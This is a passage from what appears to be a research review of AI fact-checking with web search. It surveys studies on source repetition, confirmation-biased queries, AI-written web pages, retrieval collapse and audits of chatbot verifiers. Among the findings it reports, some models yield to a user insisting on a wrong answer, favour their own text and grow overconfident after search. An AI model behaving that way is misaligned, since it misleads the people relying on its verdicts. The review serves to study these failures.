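A model can be trained to resist repetition without information about where its sources originated. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 so that its answers when a table was repeated matched its earlier answers without the repetition. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 78% to 79% and kept most of the original preference for government sources. But it also brought the model's response to two separate accounts closer to its response to one table naming both. A model trained this way might therefore undervalue a second, independent report, and the researchers don't know whether the method works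 in realistic searches.

The more exact remedies need a record of where each page got its claim. Counting one vote per root source requires knowing which root each page drew on. A correct discount also requires the reliability of each root and the dependence between its reports. Shao and colleagues supplied all of this information in the prompts for their main experiment. When they replaced the figures for dependence with one of four verbal levels, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 before. Some of this loss was unavoidable because the exact answer depends on the figures that were removed.

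The open web offers some clues about which sources copy from others. Metales and colleagues suggest using agency credits, ownership records, publication times and shared errors. Agency stories and content from a common owner made up three-quarters of the true copies in their labelled sample, so agency credits and ownership records could identify many reprints. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) found similar clues among websites that list stock prices and flights. Some displayed a partner's logo or embedded its search form, and eleven stock sites with the same layout all took their data from one company.

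The stock and flight sites also show that tracing copies is more worthwhile when the copied sites are less accurate. The eleven stock sites were 92% accurate, so counting them several times did limited harm. Accuracy in the groups of flight sites ranged from 53% to 93%, and removing the copies made the most common answers more accurate, with a larger gain for flights than for stocks.

An article that rewrites a press release without crediting it leaves few clues to its source. Even a complete map of which retrieved pages copied from which would omit the verifier's own model. A system could reduce nine reprints to one page and still count that page as confirmation of an answer the model had learned from it. To correct for this, the system would also need to know which training documents the answer came from.

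## Experiments that set evidence against a model's own wrong answer

An independent page can correct a model's error only if the verifier searches for it, finds it among the results, opens it and changes its verdict to match. What the model learned in training can interfere at each step.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model with built-in web search, whether it was accurate that "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal". The prompt was dated 8 August 2026, and Enrique Lores had been CEO since 1 March. Luna searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name and the words "CEO PayPal leadership". It got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on the site.

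The query named Chriss, so it favoured pages about him. Because he had once been CEO, PayPal's site would have a page calling him CEO whether or not he still held the job. Finding such a page is therefore almost no evidence that he still held it (the likelihood ratio is close to one), even though the page was correct when PayPal published it.

In this case better evidence existed, but Luna didn't use it. Better queries and closer reading can help only when such evidence exists. For some other claims, no page in the index settles the question, and the verifier should answer that it can't tell.

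### Queries that contain the answer

Like the expanded queries that Yoon and colleagues studied, a query built on a false premise tends to retrieve pages that share the premise. As a remedy, *FVA-RAG* (2025) proposes treating the model's first answer as a draft and searching for evidence against it.

Models don't reliably look for evidence against their own guesses unless prompted. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on finding a hidden rule by proposing triples of numbers. Suppose a model guesses that the rule is "even numbers rising by two". It would learn little from testing 8, 10, 12, because that triple also fits the rule "any rising numbers". Testing 1, 2, 3 would separate the two rules, because it fits only the second. The models often chose triples that fitted their guess. Prompting them to consider counterexamples raised the share of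 rules they discovered from 42% to 56%.

Similar advice had mixed results in search. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave models a hypothesis before they searched artificial collections, which balanced pages supporting a wrong answer against pages supporting the right one. An instruction to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 23.0 percentage points for a Qwen model and 30.1 for a GLM model, but lowered it by 10.5 for a MiniMax model. The MiniMax model opened more of the contrary pages with the instruction than without it, so exposure to them wasn't enough to improve its accuracy. The pages for each answer used different vocabulary and the search tool matched words, so a query that repeated the hypothesis would bring up pages supporting it even if the model had no preference for them.

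Naming a wrong answer in a query doesn't always make the results worse. Pagadala and colleagues gave search agents a wrong answer before they started. Qwen3.5's queries then mentioned that answer 9 points more often, and Nemotron's 2 points more often. But the pages Qwen3.5 retrieved changed no more than they did between two runs without the wrong answer, and they included slightly more of the right ones. This is probably because the questions combine several clues, and the queries still contained the other clues. A short claim, such as the one about PayPal, contains little else to search for.

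More generally, Pagadala and colleagues found that searches using model-written queries returned fewer of the right pages than searches using the original question. The gap was 7 to 13 percentage points across six models.

*Lost in the Maze* (2025) counts an agent as biased if at least half of its searches pursue the same wrong answer. Such repetition can be a sign of bias, but this measure would also include an agent that was trying to refute that answer.

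### Ranking pages and opening them

Some systems retrieve many candidate pages and then have a model reorder them (reranking). *Retrieving Facts or Reinforcing Beliefs?* (Qile Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoBiT, a test that uses paired scientific claims to measure confirmation bias in reranking and in writing the answer. Monash University, where co-author Lizhen Qu supervises a follow-up project, summarizes the finding as a preference for evidence that confirms the query's framing over evidence that refutes it. For example, an answer to "Does supplement X prevent disease Y?" can cite the positive trials and overlook the negative ones.

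Better ranking has limited value if the agent doesn't open the page. When Pagadala and colleagues returned 20 results per search instead of five, the share of right pages found rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy and the share of runs in which the agent opened a right page hardly changed.

They then put the right page at the top of the first list of results, using 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. The agents opened a decisive page in 36% to 46% of runs, compared with 8% to 32% without the change in ranking. Stating a wrong answer beforehand had no consistent effect on whether they opened one, so the agents' low rate of opening pages looks more like a general habit than an effect of having committed to an answer.

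Putting the decisive passage directly into the agent's instructions worked much better. Compared with a neutral passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Nemotron gained less mainly because in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer, even though the passage had been in its input from the start. When it gave a readable answer, it was right 21 times out of 26.

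Walters and colleagues ran a similar comparison with facts that had changed after the models' training ended, so the pages with the new facts were probably new to the models too. The models judged 50 outdated claims about which club an athlete played for, either with no evidence, with a saved list of ten search results that they could open, or with the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The table shows how often they endorsed these claims. Totals differ because some replies were empty.

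| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma never opened a page, so all its answers in the middle column came from snippets. Search results increased the number of endorsements by the other two models. Snippets probably contributed, since at least one snippet gave the old club for 33 of the 47 athletes in the main analysis. An old match report can thus confirm an outdated belief that the model learned from similar reports. However, a model that rejects almost every claim when it has no evidence would also do well in the first column.

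Gemma's accuracy also depended on the form of the question. Across all the facts, excluding abstentions, it was right on 92% of open questions such as "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?" but only 77% of claims it had to judge as accurate or not. The saved search results were the same whatever the query, so the difference must have arisen after the search. The other models, apart from a version of Gemma with reasoning turned on, showed little difference.

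Models can answer correctly from snippets alone. In the live test, Luna opened no page in 54% of its searches, yet 97.5% of its verdicts on claims were right. Across the tests with saved results, models gave outdated answers 6.4% of the time when they opened no page and 1.3% of the time when they cited a page they had opened. The models chose when to open pages, so harder questions could explain part of that gap.

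Different models tended to fail on the same prompts. On prompts where Luna had given an outdated answer using the live web, 13% of answers from the runs with saved results were also outdated, compared with 5% where Luna had been right. This is some evidence that models share errors even when they can search, which the comparisons of closed-book answers couldn't show. But most of the models had trouble with athletes' clubs, so the overlap may only mean that some subjects are hard. Some of it may also come from Luna repeating its own mistakes, since the researchers ran it on the saved results too.

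### Replaying a model's own wrong answer

Pagadala and colleagues isolated the reading step by removing search and supplying the text themselves. They asked four open-weight models 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test collection of about 100,000 documents in which people have marked the pages that answer each question. Each model first answered from memory. If the answer was wrong, the researchers saved it and later showed it to the same model.

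In each test case, the model received no passages, neutral passages without the answer, partial evidence, or complete evidence that included the answer. The conversation either left out the earlier error or presented it as the model's tentative guess, the model's confident statement, or the claim of a user who was certain of it and asked for confirmation. These combinations produced 26,665 test cases on 709 questions.

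The table shows how the earlier error changed accuracy when the evidence was complete, in percentage points relative to the same passages without it.

| Model | Questions | Model's confident earlier answer | User insists on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 285 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Nemotron | 523 | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| Gemma | 542 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 493 | −2.0 | −12.6 |

Three of the models still answered correctly 93% to 95% of the time after making a confident error. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 57%. When the user insisted, gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed, and declining is the less harmful failure in a verifier.

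All four models had made these errors from memory, so their training already inclined them towards a wrong answer even when the conversation didn't mention it. Three of them almost always gave the right answer when shown a passage containing it. This is encouraging for a verifier, but the questions are obscure, and many of the wrong answers were probably guesses. Nemotron, for example, had answered "Lunica" to a question whose answer is Afrigo Band. A model trained on thousands of repetitions of a popular misconception may be harder to correct, in line with Kawada and Kellis's finding that models adopt errors more readily when they were already inclined to make them.

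Walters and colleagues examined the internal processing of three models to see how an outdated answer can persist after a model reads a correct page. They gave the models a note naming an athlete's old club, followed by a page naming the new one. Language models process text in a series of layers, and the researchers estimated which club ranked higher at each layer. When qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b answered incorrectly, the new club ranked higher at first in the upper layers, but the old club ranked higher in the last few. When Gemma answered incorrectly, the old club stayed higher. These results show that the page had some influence even when the answer was wrong, but they don't establish what caused the reversal.

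A separate test repeated the full prompt after each page the model opened, which corrected 41 of 157 failed checks. Some failures may happen because the model stops following the task instructions while it reads.

### When the evidence is missing

When models gave a definite answer, they were far more likely to repeat their earlier wrong answer if the passages didn't contain the right one. After a confident error, models repeated it in 82% of their definite answers with neutral passages, 53% with partial evidence and 9% with complete evidence.

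The better response to neutral passages is to abstain, which Gemma did in 58% of cases and Nemotron in less than 1%. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer, but it repeated its own error on 160 of them when the researchers replayed that error as a confident statement. A verifier that works in the same conversation as the original answer runs this risk. Using a fresh conversation would remove the earlier statement, but the verifier would still see the claim it has to check.

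Verifiers can also treat a page as support when it contains only part of the evidence a claim needs. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGROUND*, gave models from 2024 a claim with a set of supporting statements and asked whether the claim followed. One claim was that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer. Given only the statement that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth, Claude 3 Sonnet and the smallest Llama model both judged that the claim followed, apparently filling in the missing facts from memory.

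On science statements like this one, Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 99.7% of the complete sets but correctly rejected only 17% of the incomplete ones, while GPT-4o rejected 34%. Smaller models trained to judge whether one text follows from another rejected 79% to 84% of the incomplete sets, but they also rejected more of the complete ones.

The test counts some sensible judgments as errors. Cheng and colleagues made the incomplete sets by removing statements at random, so a set could be missing only the fact that a hemisphere is a kind of place, and accepting the claim without that fact would still count as an error. The language models rejected sets more often when the claims were made from questions that require combining several facts. They rejected 55% to 95% of the incomplete sets in the HotpotQA collection and 84% to 98% in MuSiQue, though they also rejected 41% to 69% of MuSiQue's complete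 sets. They may have learned fewer of the missing facts in training, or the reasoning may have been harder for them.

Filling gaps from memory does little harm when the memory is right, as it was for the sunlight claim. But if the model has learned a myth as fact, it could label the myth as supported after reading a page that only covers the same subject. The verdict would then come from the model's memory despite citing the page, and counting the page as evidence would count that memory twice.

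Search can make models less likely to abstain even when it finds nothing useful. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that nine models correctly declined an average of 54.7% of unanswerable questions without search and 47.7% with it.

### Closed models on the live web

Apart from Luna, the models in the tests of opening and reading were open-weight, and most of the tests used fixed collections or saved results. *Look It Up* provides a check on closed models with live search, sorting the failures of its four models by cause. Most failures came from bad queries and poor sources. In only 7% to 17% of failures, depending on the model and the type of question, had the model retrieved the right information but not used it.

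These shares are approximate. GPT-5's figures for recent facts add up to 107%, and the providers don't disclose the ranked results, so the annotators had an incomplete view of what each model had found. But the pattern matches the supplied-evidence experiment, where most models followed a decisive passage once they had it, which suggests that getting the right text to the model was a bigger problem than getting the model to follow it.

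On recent facts, the four models were right 61% to 71% of the time with their built-in search. When a simple outside program ran a Google search for every question and gave the same models a summary of the top two titles and snippets, their accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. Many of the original failures therefore involved available evidence that the models didn't use.

Search also made the models overconfident. On older facts, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 0.08 to 0.14 without search, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.17 to 0.27 with it. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people also became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A verifier's confidence after a search is therefore a poor guide to whether the search found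 evidence that could have changed its answer.

Pagadala and colleagues recommend recording every query, the ranked results, the pages opened and the passages that reached the model. Such a log would have shown that Luna searched only for Chriss and opened nothing, but not whether a better page existed elsewhere. The researchers could tell unused evidence from unavailable evidence because the right pages in their test collections were marked in advance. Nobody has marked the right pages on the open web, so when a live search finds no contradiction, the claim may be true, the correction may be missing, or the verifier may have searched in the wrong place.

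## Surveys of AI-written web text and simulations of its retrieval

Language models wrote some of the pages that a verifier retrieves. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 estimate that AI wrote between 10% and 50% of the web, and their estimates differ mainly because they count different kinds of page. None of the surveys can count the pages written by the verifier's own model, because their detectors estimate whether a model wrote a page but not which model.

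### All pages, new pages and articles

The lowest figure covers pages of every age. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives, dating from January 2021 to July 2026, for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* In the July 2026 sample, 10% of the pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them.

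The researchers used Open Pangram, a small language model that separates AI text from human text by patterns in word choice and sentence structure. It gives each page a score from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI), and the researchers flagged every page that scored at least 0.2. They flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, when AI text was rare, so most of those flags were probably mistakes. The same error rate would account for about 90 of the 1,000 flags in July 2026.

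The detector's false positives matter most where AI text is rarest. In samples from 2026, it flagged 9.35% of pages on .com domains, 4.59% on .org, 1.03% on .edu and 0.76% on .gov. The .gov figure is about five pages out of 669, and some of those may be false positives, because the detector also flagged 0.2% to 0.4% of .gov pages from before ChatGPT existed. A verifier that finds its evidence on government and university sites will therefore retrieve little AI-written text, though many claims never appear on such sites.

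Detectors are better at estimating totals than at classifying single pages. Pangram's commercial detector agreed with the open one on 96% of 62,370 pages, but two detectors that each flag about one page in twenty would agree about 90% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.61. A verifier would have to rely on these less reliable single-page classifications to discard AI-written pages.

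Many pages in the July sample are older than ChatGPT, so no chatbot can have written them. Among pages dated after its release on 30 November 2022, the AI share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of the pages in a sample have a publication date in their code, so this figure comes from a non-random selection of at most 1,500 pages. News and blogging software usually adds the date automatically, while a shop's product page or a club's home page may have none. If AI writing is more common in blog posts than on club pages, 35% is too high an estimate for new pages in general.

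Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, got the same number using a different archive. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive, took the earliest saved copy of each, and estimated that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks because the estimates describe dates a year apart and both depend on Pangram's detectors, so they could share the same errors.

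The highest estimate, which covers only articles, comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies appear in search results and AI answers. Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles of at least 100 words with a publication date and averaged the results of three detectors. It found that 49.9% of the articles from the first quarter of 2026 were mostly AI-written, and the share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Each detector wrongly flagged under 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. On average, each also missed under 2% of articles that models had written from a summary, but Graphite didn't test them on AI drafts that people had edited.

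### The pages that searches return

AI-written pages affect a verifier only if its search returns them. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* (2025) reported that AI had generated 14% of the articles ranking in Google and 18% of those cited by ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity. These figures may be too high, because the detector Graphite used that year wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles as AI-generated, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). With that error rate, a measured 14% corresponds to a true share of about 10%.

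Google may keep out AI text less well than the gap between 50% and 14% suggests, because the 50% covers new articles, while search engines also rank articles from before ChatGPT. In the earlier comparison, Bing's results had a larger share of AI-written sites than Common Crawl did.

A newer study, *RAG Collapse* (2026), reports a much higher figure. Druck and Smith, who both work at Graphite, collected the pages that ChatGPT cited in answer to about 1,000 questions and ran them through one of the three detectors. It classified 38.9% as AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. These shares include pages that the detector labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing. Most of the questions asked for comparisons of products, restaurants and the like, which attract a lot of marketing copy. In June the share was 45.8% for those questions and 27.5% for the rest.

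The difference between 18% and 42.7% therefore does not reliably measure growth. No known survey covers the queries that verifiers write, and a search about death rates may return very different pages from a search about the best running shoes.

### Accuracy and variety

An AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether months with more AI text also had more factual errors, and found no significant link (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27). A language model picked out claims from the pages, and 50 online workers searched for evidence on them. The test was small, since each worker checked claims from only five articles, which averaged fewer than eight articles for each of the 33 months.

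The test also counted a claim as an error only if reliable evidence contradicted it. The travel site's invented Tuesday market would probably have been labelled "not enough evidence", because nobody publishes a page saying that a village has no market. Verifiers also have trouble catching errors of this kind, so the result is least informative about the errors they are most likely to miss.

The same researchers did find less variety among AI-written pages, which were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, although both similarity scores were very low (0.070 for AI-written pages and 0.053 for the others, on a scale where 1 means identical).

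Whether searching still widens the range of claims is a separate question. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen, had 27 models write about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, with 200 prompts per topic. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and calculated

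diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. If four different claims each turn up equally often, the diversity is 4. If one of them makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, it is only about 1.2.

For comparison, the researchers took up to 40 of Google's top pages for each topic. The pages had an average diversity of 3,110, while GPT-5, the most varied model, reached 2,621. The pages were therefore at least 18.7% more varied, and probably more so, because the samples of search results were often less complete than the samples from models. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the press release, turns this round and calls GPT-5 at least 18.7% less varied, although the averages give 15.7%. Anyone who looks up the figure can now find both versions.)

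Models have become more varied over the past three years, except for the Qwen family. Giving them passages from the top 20 search results raised their average diversity by about 70%. The gain was larger on topics where the search results were more varied, so it depends on what people continue to publish.

This helps verifiers somewhat, because ordinary search still turns up claims that models rarely produce on their own. But the measure counts false claims as much as true ones, and it doesn't record where a page got its information. Forty pages about the Berlin Wall may differ on hundreds of details and still share one source for the detail being checked.

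### Stable accuracy with fewer independent sources

Two simulations from 2026 examine what could happen as AI-written pages accumulate. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with 1,000 search queries with reference answers and collected ten web pages for each query from Google. They then used GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to simulate a content farm. For each query, the model wrote 20 articles, each based on a random selection of the ten original pages, with instructions to include their distinctive keywords.

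The researchers added one synthetic article per query in each round, so after 20 rounds two-thirds of the pool was synthetic. One of two ranking methods chose the top ten pages, and GPT-5-nano answered from them. The first method, BM25, matches keywords and gives rare words more weight. The second used GPT-5-nano to rank the pages.

| Synthetic share of the pool | Synthetic share of top ten (keywords) | Right answers (keywords) | Synthetic share of top ten (model) | Right answers (model) |
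|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 69.5% | 45% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 69.1% | 76% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 67.7% | 80% | 70.2% |

Synthetic articles were overrepresented in the top ten, unsurprisingly, since GPT-5-nano had written them to rank well. Accuracy barely changed. A larger model checked the pages against the reference answers and judged 66.8% of the synthetic articles correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals. This is probably because each synthetic article drew on several pages and could include an answer that some of them lacked.

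Stable accuracy can conceal differences in how reliable individual answers are. If a verifier adopts the majority answer from three independent pages, each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question, it is right 89.6% of the time. The pages all agree on 52% of the questions, and on those the verifier is right 98.5% of the time. On the rest it is right only 80% of the time, but the disagreement between pages is a sign that the answer is less reliable.

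Suppose a content farm reads the three pages, adopts their majority answer to each question, and publishes three articles that push the originals out of the search results. The verifier is still right 89.6% of the time, so an accuracy test would show no change. But the pages now agree on every question, including those where the originals disagreed. If the verifier still treats unanimous pages as 98.5% reliable, its actual error rate on them is 10.4%, almost seven times the assumed 1.5%.

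Yu and colleagues describe the loss as one of source diversity and don't measure how far the pages' errors depend on each other, but their design makes dependence very likely. By the last round, 30 pages are candidates for ten places, and the 20 synthetic ones contain only material from the original ten and what GPT-5-nano added from memory. Those additions would be the worst kind of support for a verifier that runs on the same model.

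In a second scenario, GPT-5-nano wrote articles without seeing the original pages and then replaced correct details with plausible wrong ones. When these articles made up two-thirds of the pool, they filled 19% of the top ten places under keyword ranking and 0.1% under ranking by the model. The answering model hardly ever cited them, and accuracy under keyword ranking fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

Yu and colleagues describe the model's ranking as resilient to false content. That may be too generous, because the judge rated 38% of these articles correct, and the ranking excluded nearly all of those too. It probably penalized the articles for their clickbait style or their looser fit to the query. A carefully written false article might rank much higher.

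### Answers that settle on a model's own articles

In Yu and colleagues' first scenario, the synthetic articles summarized other people's pages. Druck and Smith simulated a tighter loop, in which a model reads articles it wrote from its own earlier answers. Their title refers to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the practice of answering from retrieved text, and to model collapse, which repeated training can cause, although they did not retrain the model.

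Their Replace One procedure works as follows, with "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" as the example (Twitch is a site for live video):

1. The model answers the question ten times from the same set of between five and ten web pages, which a commercial AI system had cited for that question.
2. The model expands one of those answers into an online article, with the instruction not to change the answer.
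3. The article replaces one of the original pages, and the model answers ten more times.
4. The steps repeat for up to 20 rounds. By round ten, no original page is left.

In the first round, GPT-5.2 named some streamers in all ten answers and others in only two. By round five, each streamer appeared either in every answer or in none. One streamer named in half of the first-round answers was now in all of them, while another who had appeared frequently was gone. When the researchers ran the simulation nine times, different streamers remained each time. The final agreement therefore depended partly on which answers happened to become articles.

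Druck and Smith count a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers name exactly the same things. For other questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, every sampled pair of answers must be paraphrases, as judged by GPT-5.2. Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) collapsed. The total includes two designs besides Replace One. One replaces every page in each round, and the other adds the new articles to a pool from which a search tool selects. The pool design is the most realistic, and 74% to 83% of its simulations collapsed, depending on the questions and the version of GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were tested only with Replace One, and 69% to 98% of their simulations collapsed.

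Replacing a single article raised the share of collapsed questions from 3% to 23% among comparison questions and from 21% to 51% among the others.

As a control, the researchers ran the simulation without adding any self-authored articles, and the answers kept their ordinary variation, so repeatedly answering the same question isn't enough to cause collapse. The control doesn't show that the model's own authorship is the cause, because no run replaced a page with a new article by a person or a different model. Any new article that answers the question directly and completely might have some of the same effect. Consistent with this, collapse was slower and less frequent when the search tool returned smaller pieces of text.

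In a separate analysis of the round after the first replacement, the model cited 38.9% of the self-authored articles, 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classified as AI-written, and 7.4% of the human-written ones. AI authorship in general made little difference. To check whether the self-authored articles were simply better, GPT-5.2 scored every page on eight qualities, including accuracy, relevance and how directly it answered the question. Among pages with top marks for relevance, organization and directness, the model cited 38.2% of its own (75 articles) and 13.3% of the others (118 pages). In a regression controlling for all eight scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to the citation rate.

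This is fairly good evidence of self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text, but the cause could be either style or content. The model wrote the article from an answer it had drawn from the same set of pages, so the article's conclusion was one the model was likely to reach again. Druck and Smith suggest adding an article that gives a different answer, which would help separate the two explanations.

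A preference for matching content would be the more worrying result for a verifier, because the travel site's page about the Tuesday market would then carry extra weight for repeating what the model already tends to say. That would fit Kawada and Kellis's results on errors that a model already leans towards.

### From favourite streamers to factual claims

The 79.6% figure does not directly measure accuracy. Druck and Smith deliberately left out factual questions because these have one correct answer, so a model should give the same answer every time. There is no correct list of the best streamers, so a list that never changes is no less true than one that varies.

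The simulations also added no new human-written pages. On the real web, a popular newcomer would attract new coverage that could displace the old articles. The researchers left this out because they would have had to guess how much people would publish and how quickly. They also don't claim that collapse is already happening. They couldn't tell which of the AI-written pages in ChatGPT's citations came from ChatGPT's own answers, so the share of self-authored references in live search is unknown.

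The mechanism could still matter for facts that a model is unsure about. Suppose a model that knows nothing about a village is asked ten times for its market day, and it answers Tuesday four times and other days the rest. The variation is a useful sign that it is guessing. If its search then returns an article based on one of the Tuesday answers, it may answer Tuesday all ten times. The sign of guessing would be gone, even though the article added no evidence about the market. This is an inference from questions of taste to questions of fact. It would be easy to test by running Replace One on obscure questions with known answers.

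### Filtering out AI-written pages

One remedy is to remove AI-written pages before the verifier reads them. If a detector independently missed each such page 2% of the time, it would let through at least one of ten 18% of the time. Druck and Smith point out that even a few misses could matter if one self-authored article can trigger collapse. Detectors also perform worse on text from unfamiliar models and on text altered to evade them.

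The filter would also discard useful pages, such as the synthetic articles in Yu and colleagues' first scenario, which were correct more often than the other pages.

More seriously, a detector examines wording, while independence depends on where the facts came from. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that people now use AI to outline, draft, rewrite or edit their work. An engineer's measurements of a bridge are independent evidence even if a chatbot polishes the report, but a detector may flag the report. If a travel writer asks a chatbot for market days and then writes the article by hand, the information still comes from the chatbot, but the detector would let the article through.

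## Audits of fact-checking with live web search

Live search usually helps chatbots judge claims that professional fact-checkers have already covered. It is less reliable for new, local or obscure claims, where a search may return nothing relevant or only pages that repeat the claim. Researchers, journalists and companies have tested this on working systems, but some used claims from published fact-checks, which the systems could then find online.

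### Political claims with a published fact-check

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, had rated between 2007 and October 2024. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek and are now one or two generations old. For each claim, the models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (false and ridiculous), or answer that they lacked enough information. The main comparison covers 6,137 claims.

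The models worked from memory, with built-in web search where they had it, or with six short summaries of PolitiFact articles. GPT-3.5 had written the summaries, and a search tool picked the six closest to each claim. The researchers scored each rating by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each rating, precision is the share of the model's uses that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model matches. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 is the average F1 over the six ratings. A perfect score is 1.

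| Macro F1 | Memory only | Web search | Summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The summaries produced the largest gain. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limit on these models is access to the right information, not their reasoning about it. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's rating, which was the answer the model had to give. The right summary was among the six for 98% of claims, so a program that recognized it and copied the rating would have been right on 98%. GPT-4o was right on 86%. This shows that models can look up an existing verdict fairly well, but not how well they would reach one from evidence. Deleting the ratings wouldn't solve the problem, because the researchers had also asked GPT-3.5 to include each article's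 main conclusion.

The web search results have a milder version of the same problem. With search and no summaries, 46% of GPT-4o's answers linked to the PolitiFact article that supplied the correct rating. Among its answers with any link, the share was 72%. Finding that article helps someone who wants to know whether a politician's claim is true, since PolitiFact's reporters may have consulted records and witnesses. But it makes the test circular, because a model that copied a PolitiFact mistake would be marked correct. The researchers don't separately report how the models did when they didn't cite the article, and those results would be better evidence of how they handle claims that nobody has checked yet.

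Search also worked very differently across companies. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly worse with search than without it, and only 14 of its 6,137 answers contained a link.

GPT-4o with both search and summaries got about 490 ratings wrong. PolitiFact had rated about 300 of those claims "Pants on Fire", and the model probably called most of them "False", which would mean it still recognized them as untrue. A more serious limitation, which Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also mentions, is that most of the claims were old by the time of the test. The models could do worse on breaking news.

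### More verdicts and more mistakes

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) tested GPT-4o on claims that had no existing fact-check. They had GPT-4o write 47 news stories from prompts with deliberate errors, such as the wrong date for a tennis final, and extracted 697 claims by hand. GPT-4o then judged each claim, first without search results and then with up to five from Google. The researchers checked the claims themselves.

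| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, memory | True claims, search | False claims, memory | False claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 143 | 112 | 206 | 381 |
| Wrong | 4 | 24 | 29 | 68 |
| None | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 |

Web search cut the share of claims that GPT-4o left without a verdict from 45% to 16%, but raised the share it judged wrongly from 4.7% to 13%. The net result was 144 more right verdicts and 59 more wrong ones. When GPT-4o gave a verdict, it was wrong 9% of the time from memory and 16% with search.

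The gain came entirely from false claims. On true claims, search reduced accuracy from 87% to 68%. Because 76% of the claims were false, a program that called everything false would have beaten GPT-4o with search, which was right on 71%. Google returned nothing for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them and was right on 64. Yao and colleagues suggest that the empty results prompted it to guess "false". That guess is usually right in a set of mostly false claims, but it would reject many true ones elsewhere.

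Of the 92 wrong verdicts with search, the researchers attribute 55 to irrelevant results, 10 to missing results and 27 to faulty reasoning.

The experiment also gives slight evidence that a checker may share errors with the writer when both are the same model. Working from memory, GPT-4o misjudged 33 of the claims from its own stories, while GLM-4, a model from another developer, misjudged 12. On claims from GLM-4's stories, GPT-4o made 9 mistakes and GLM-4 made 15. Each model did worse than the other on its own output, though the numbers are small. The researchers tested search only on GPT-4o's own claims, so they can't say whether search narrows this gap.

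### Credible sources and true answers

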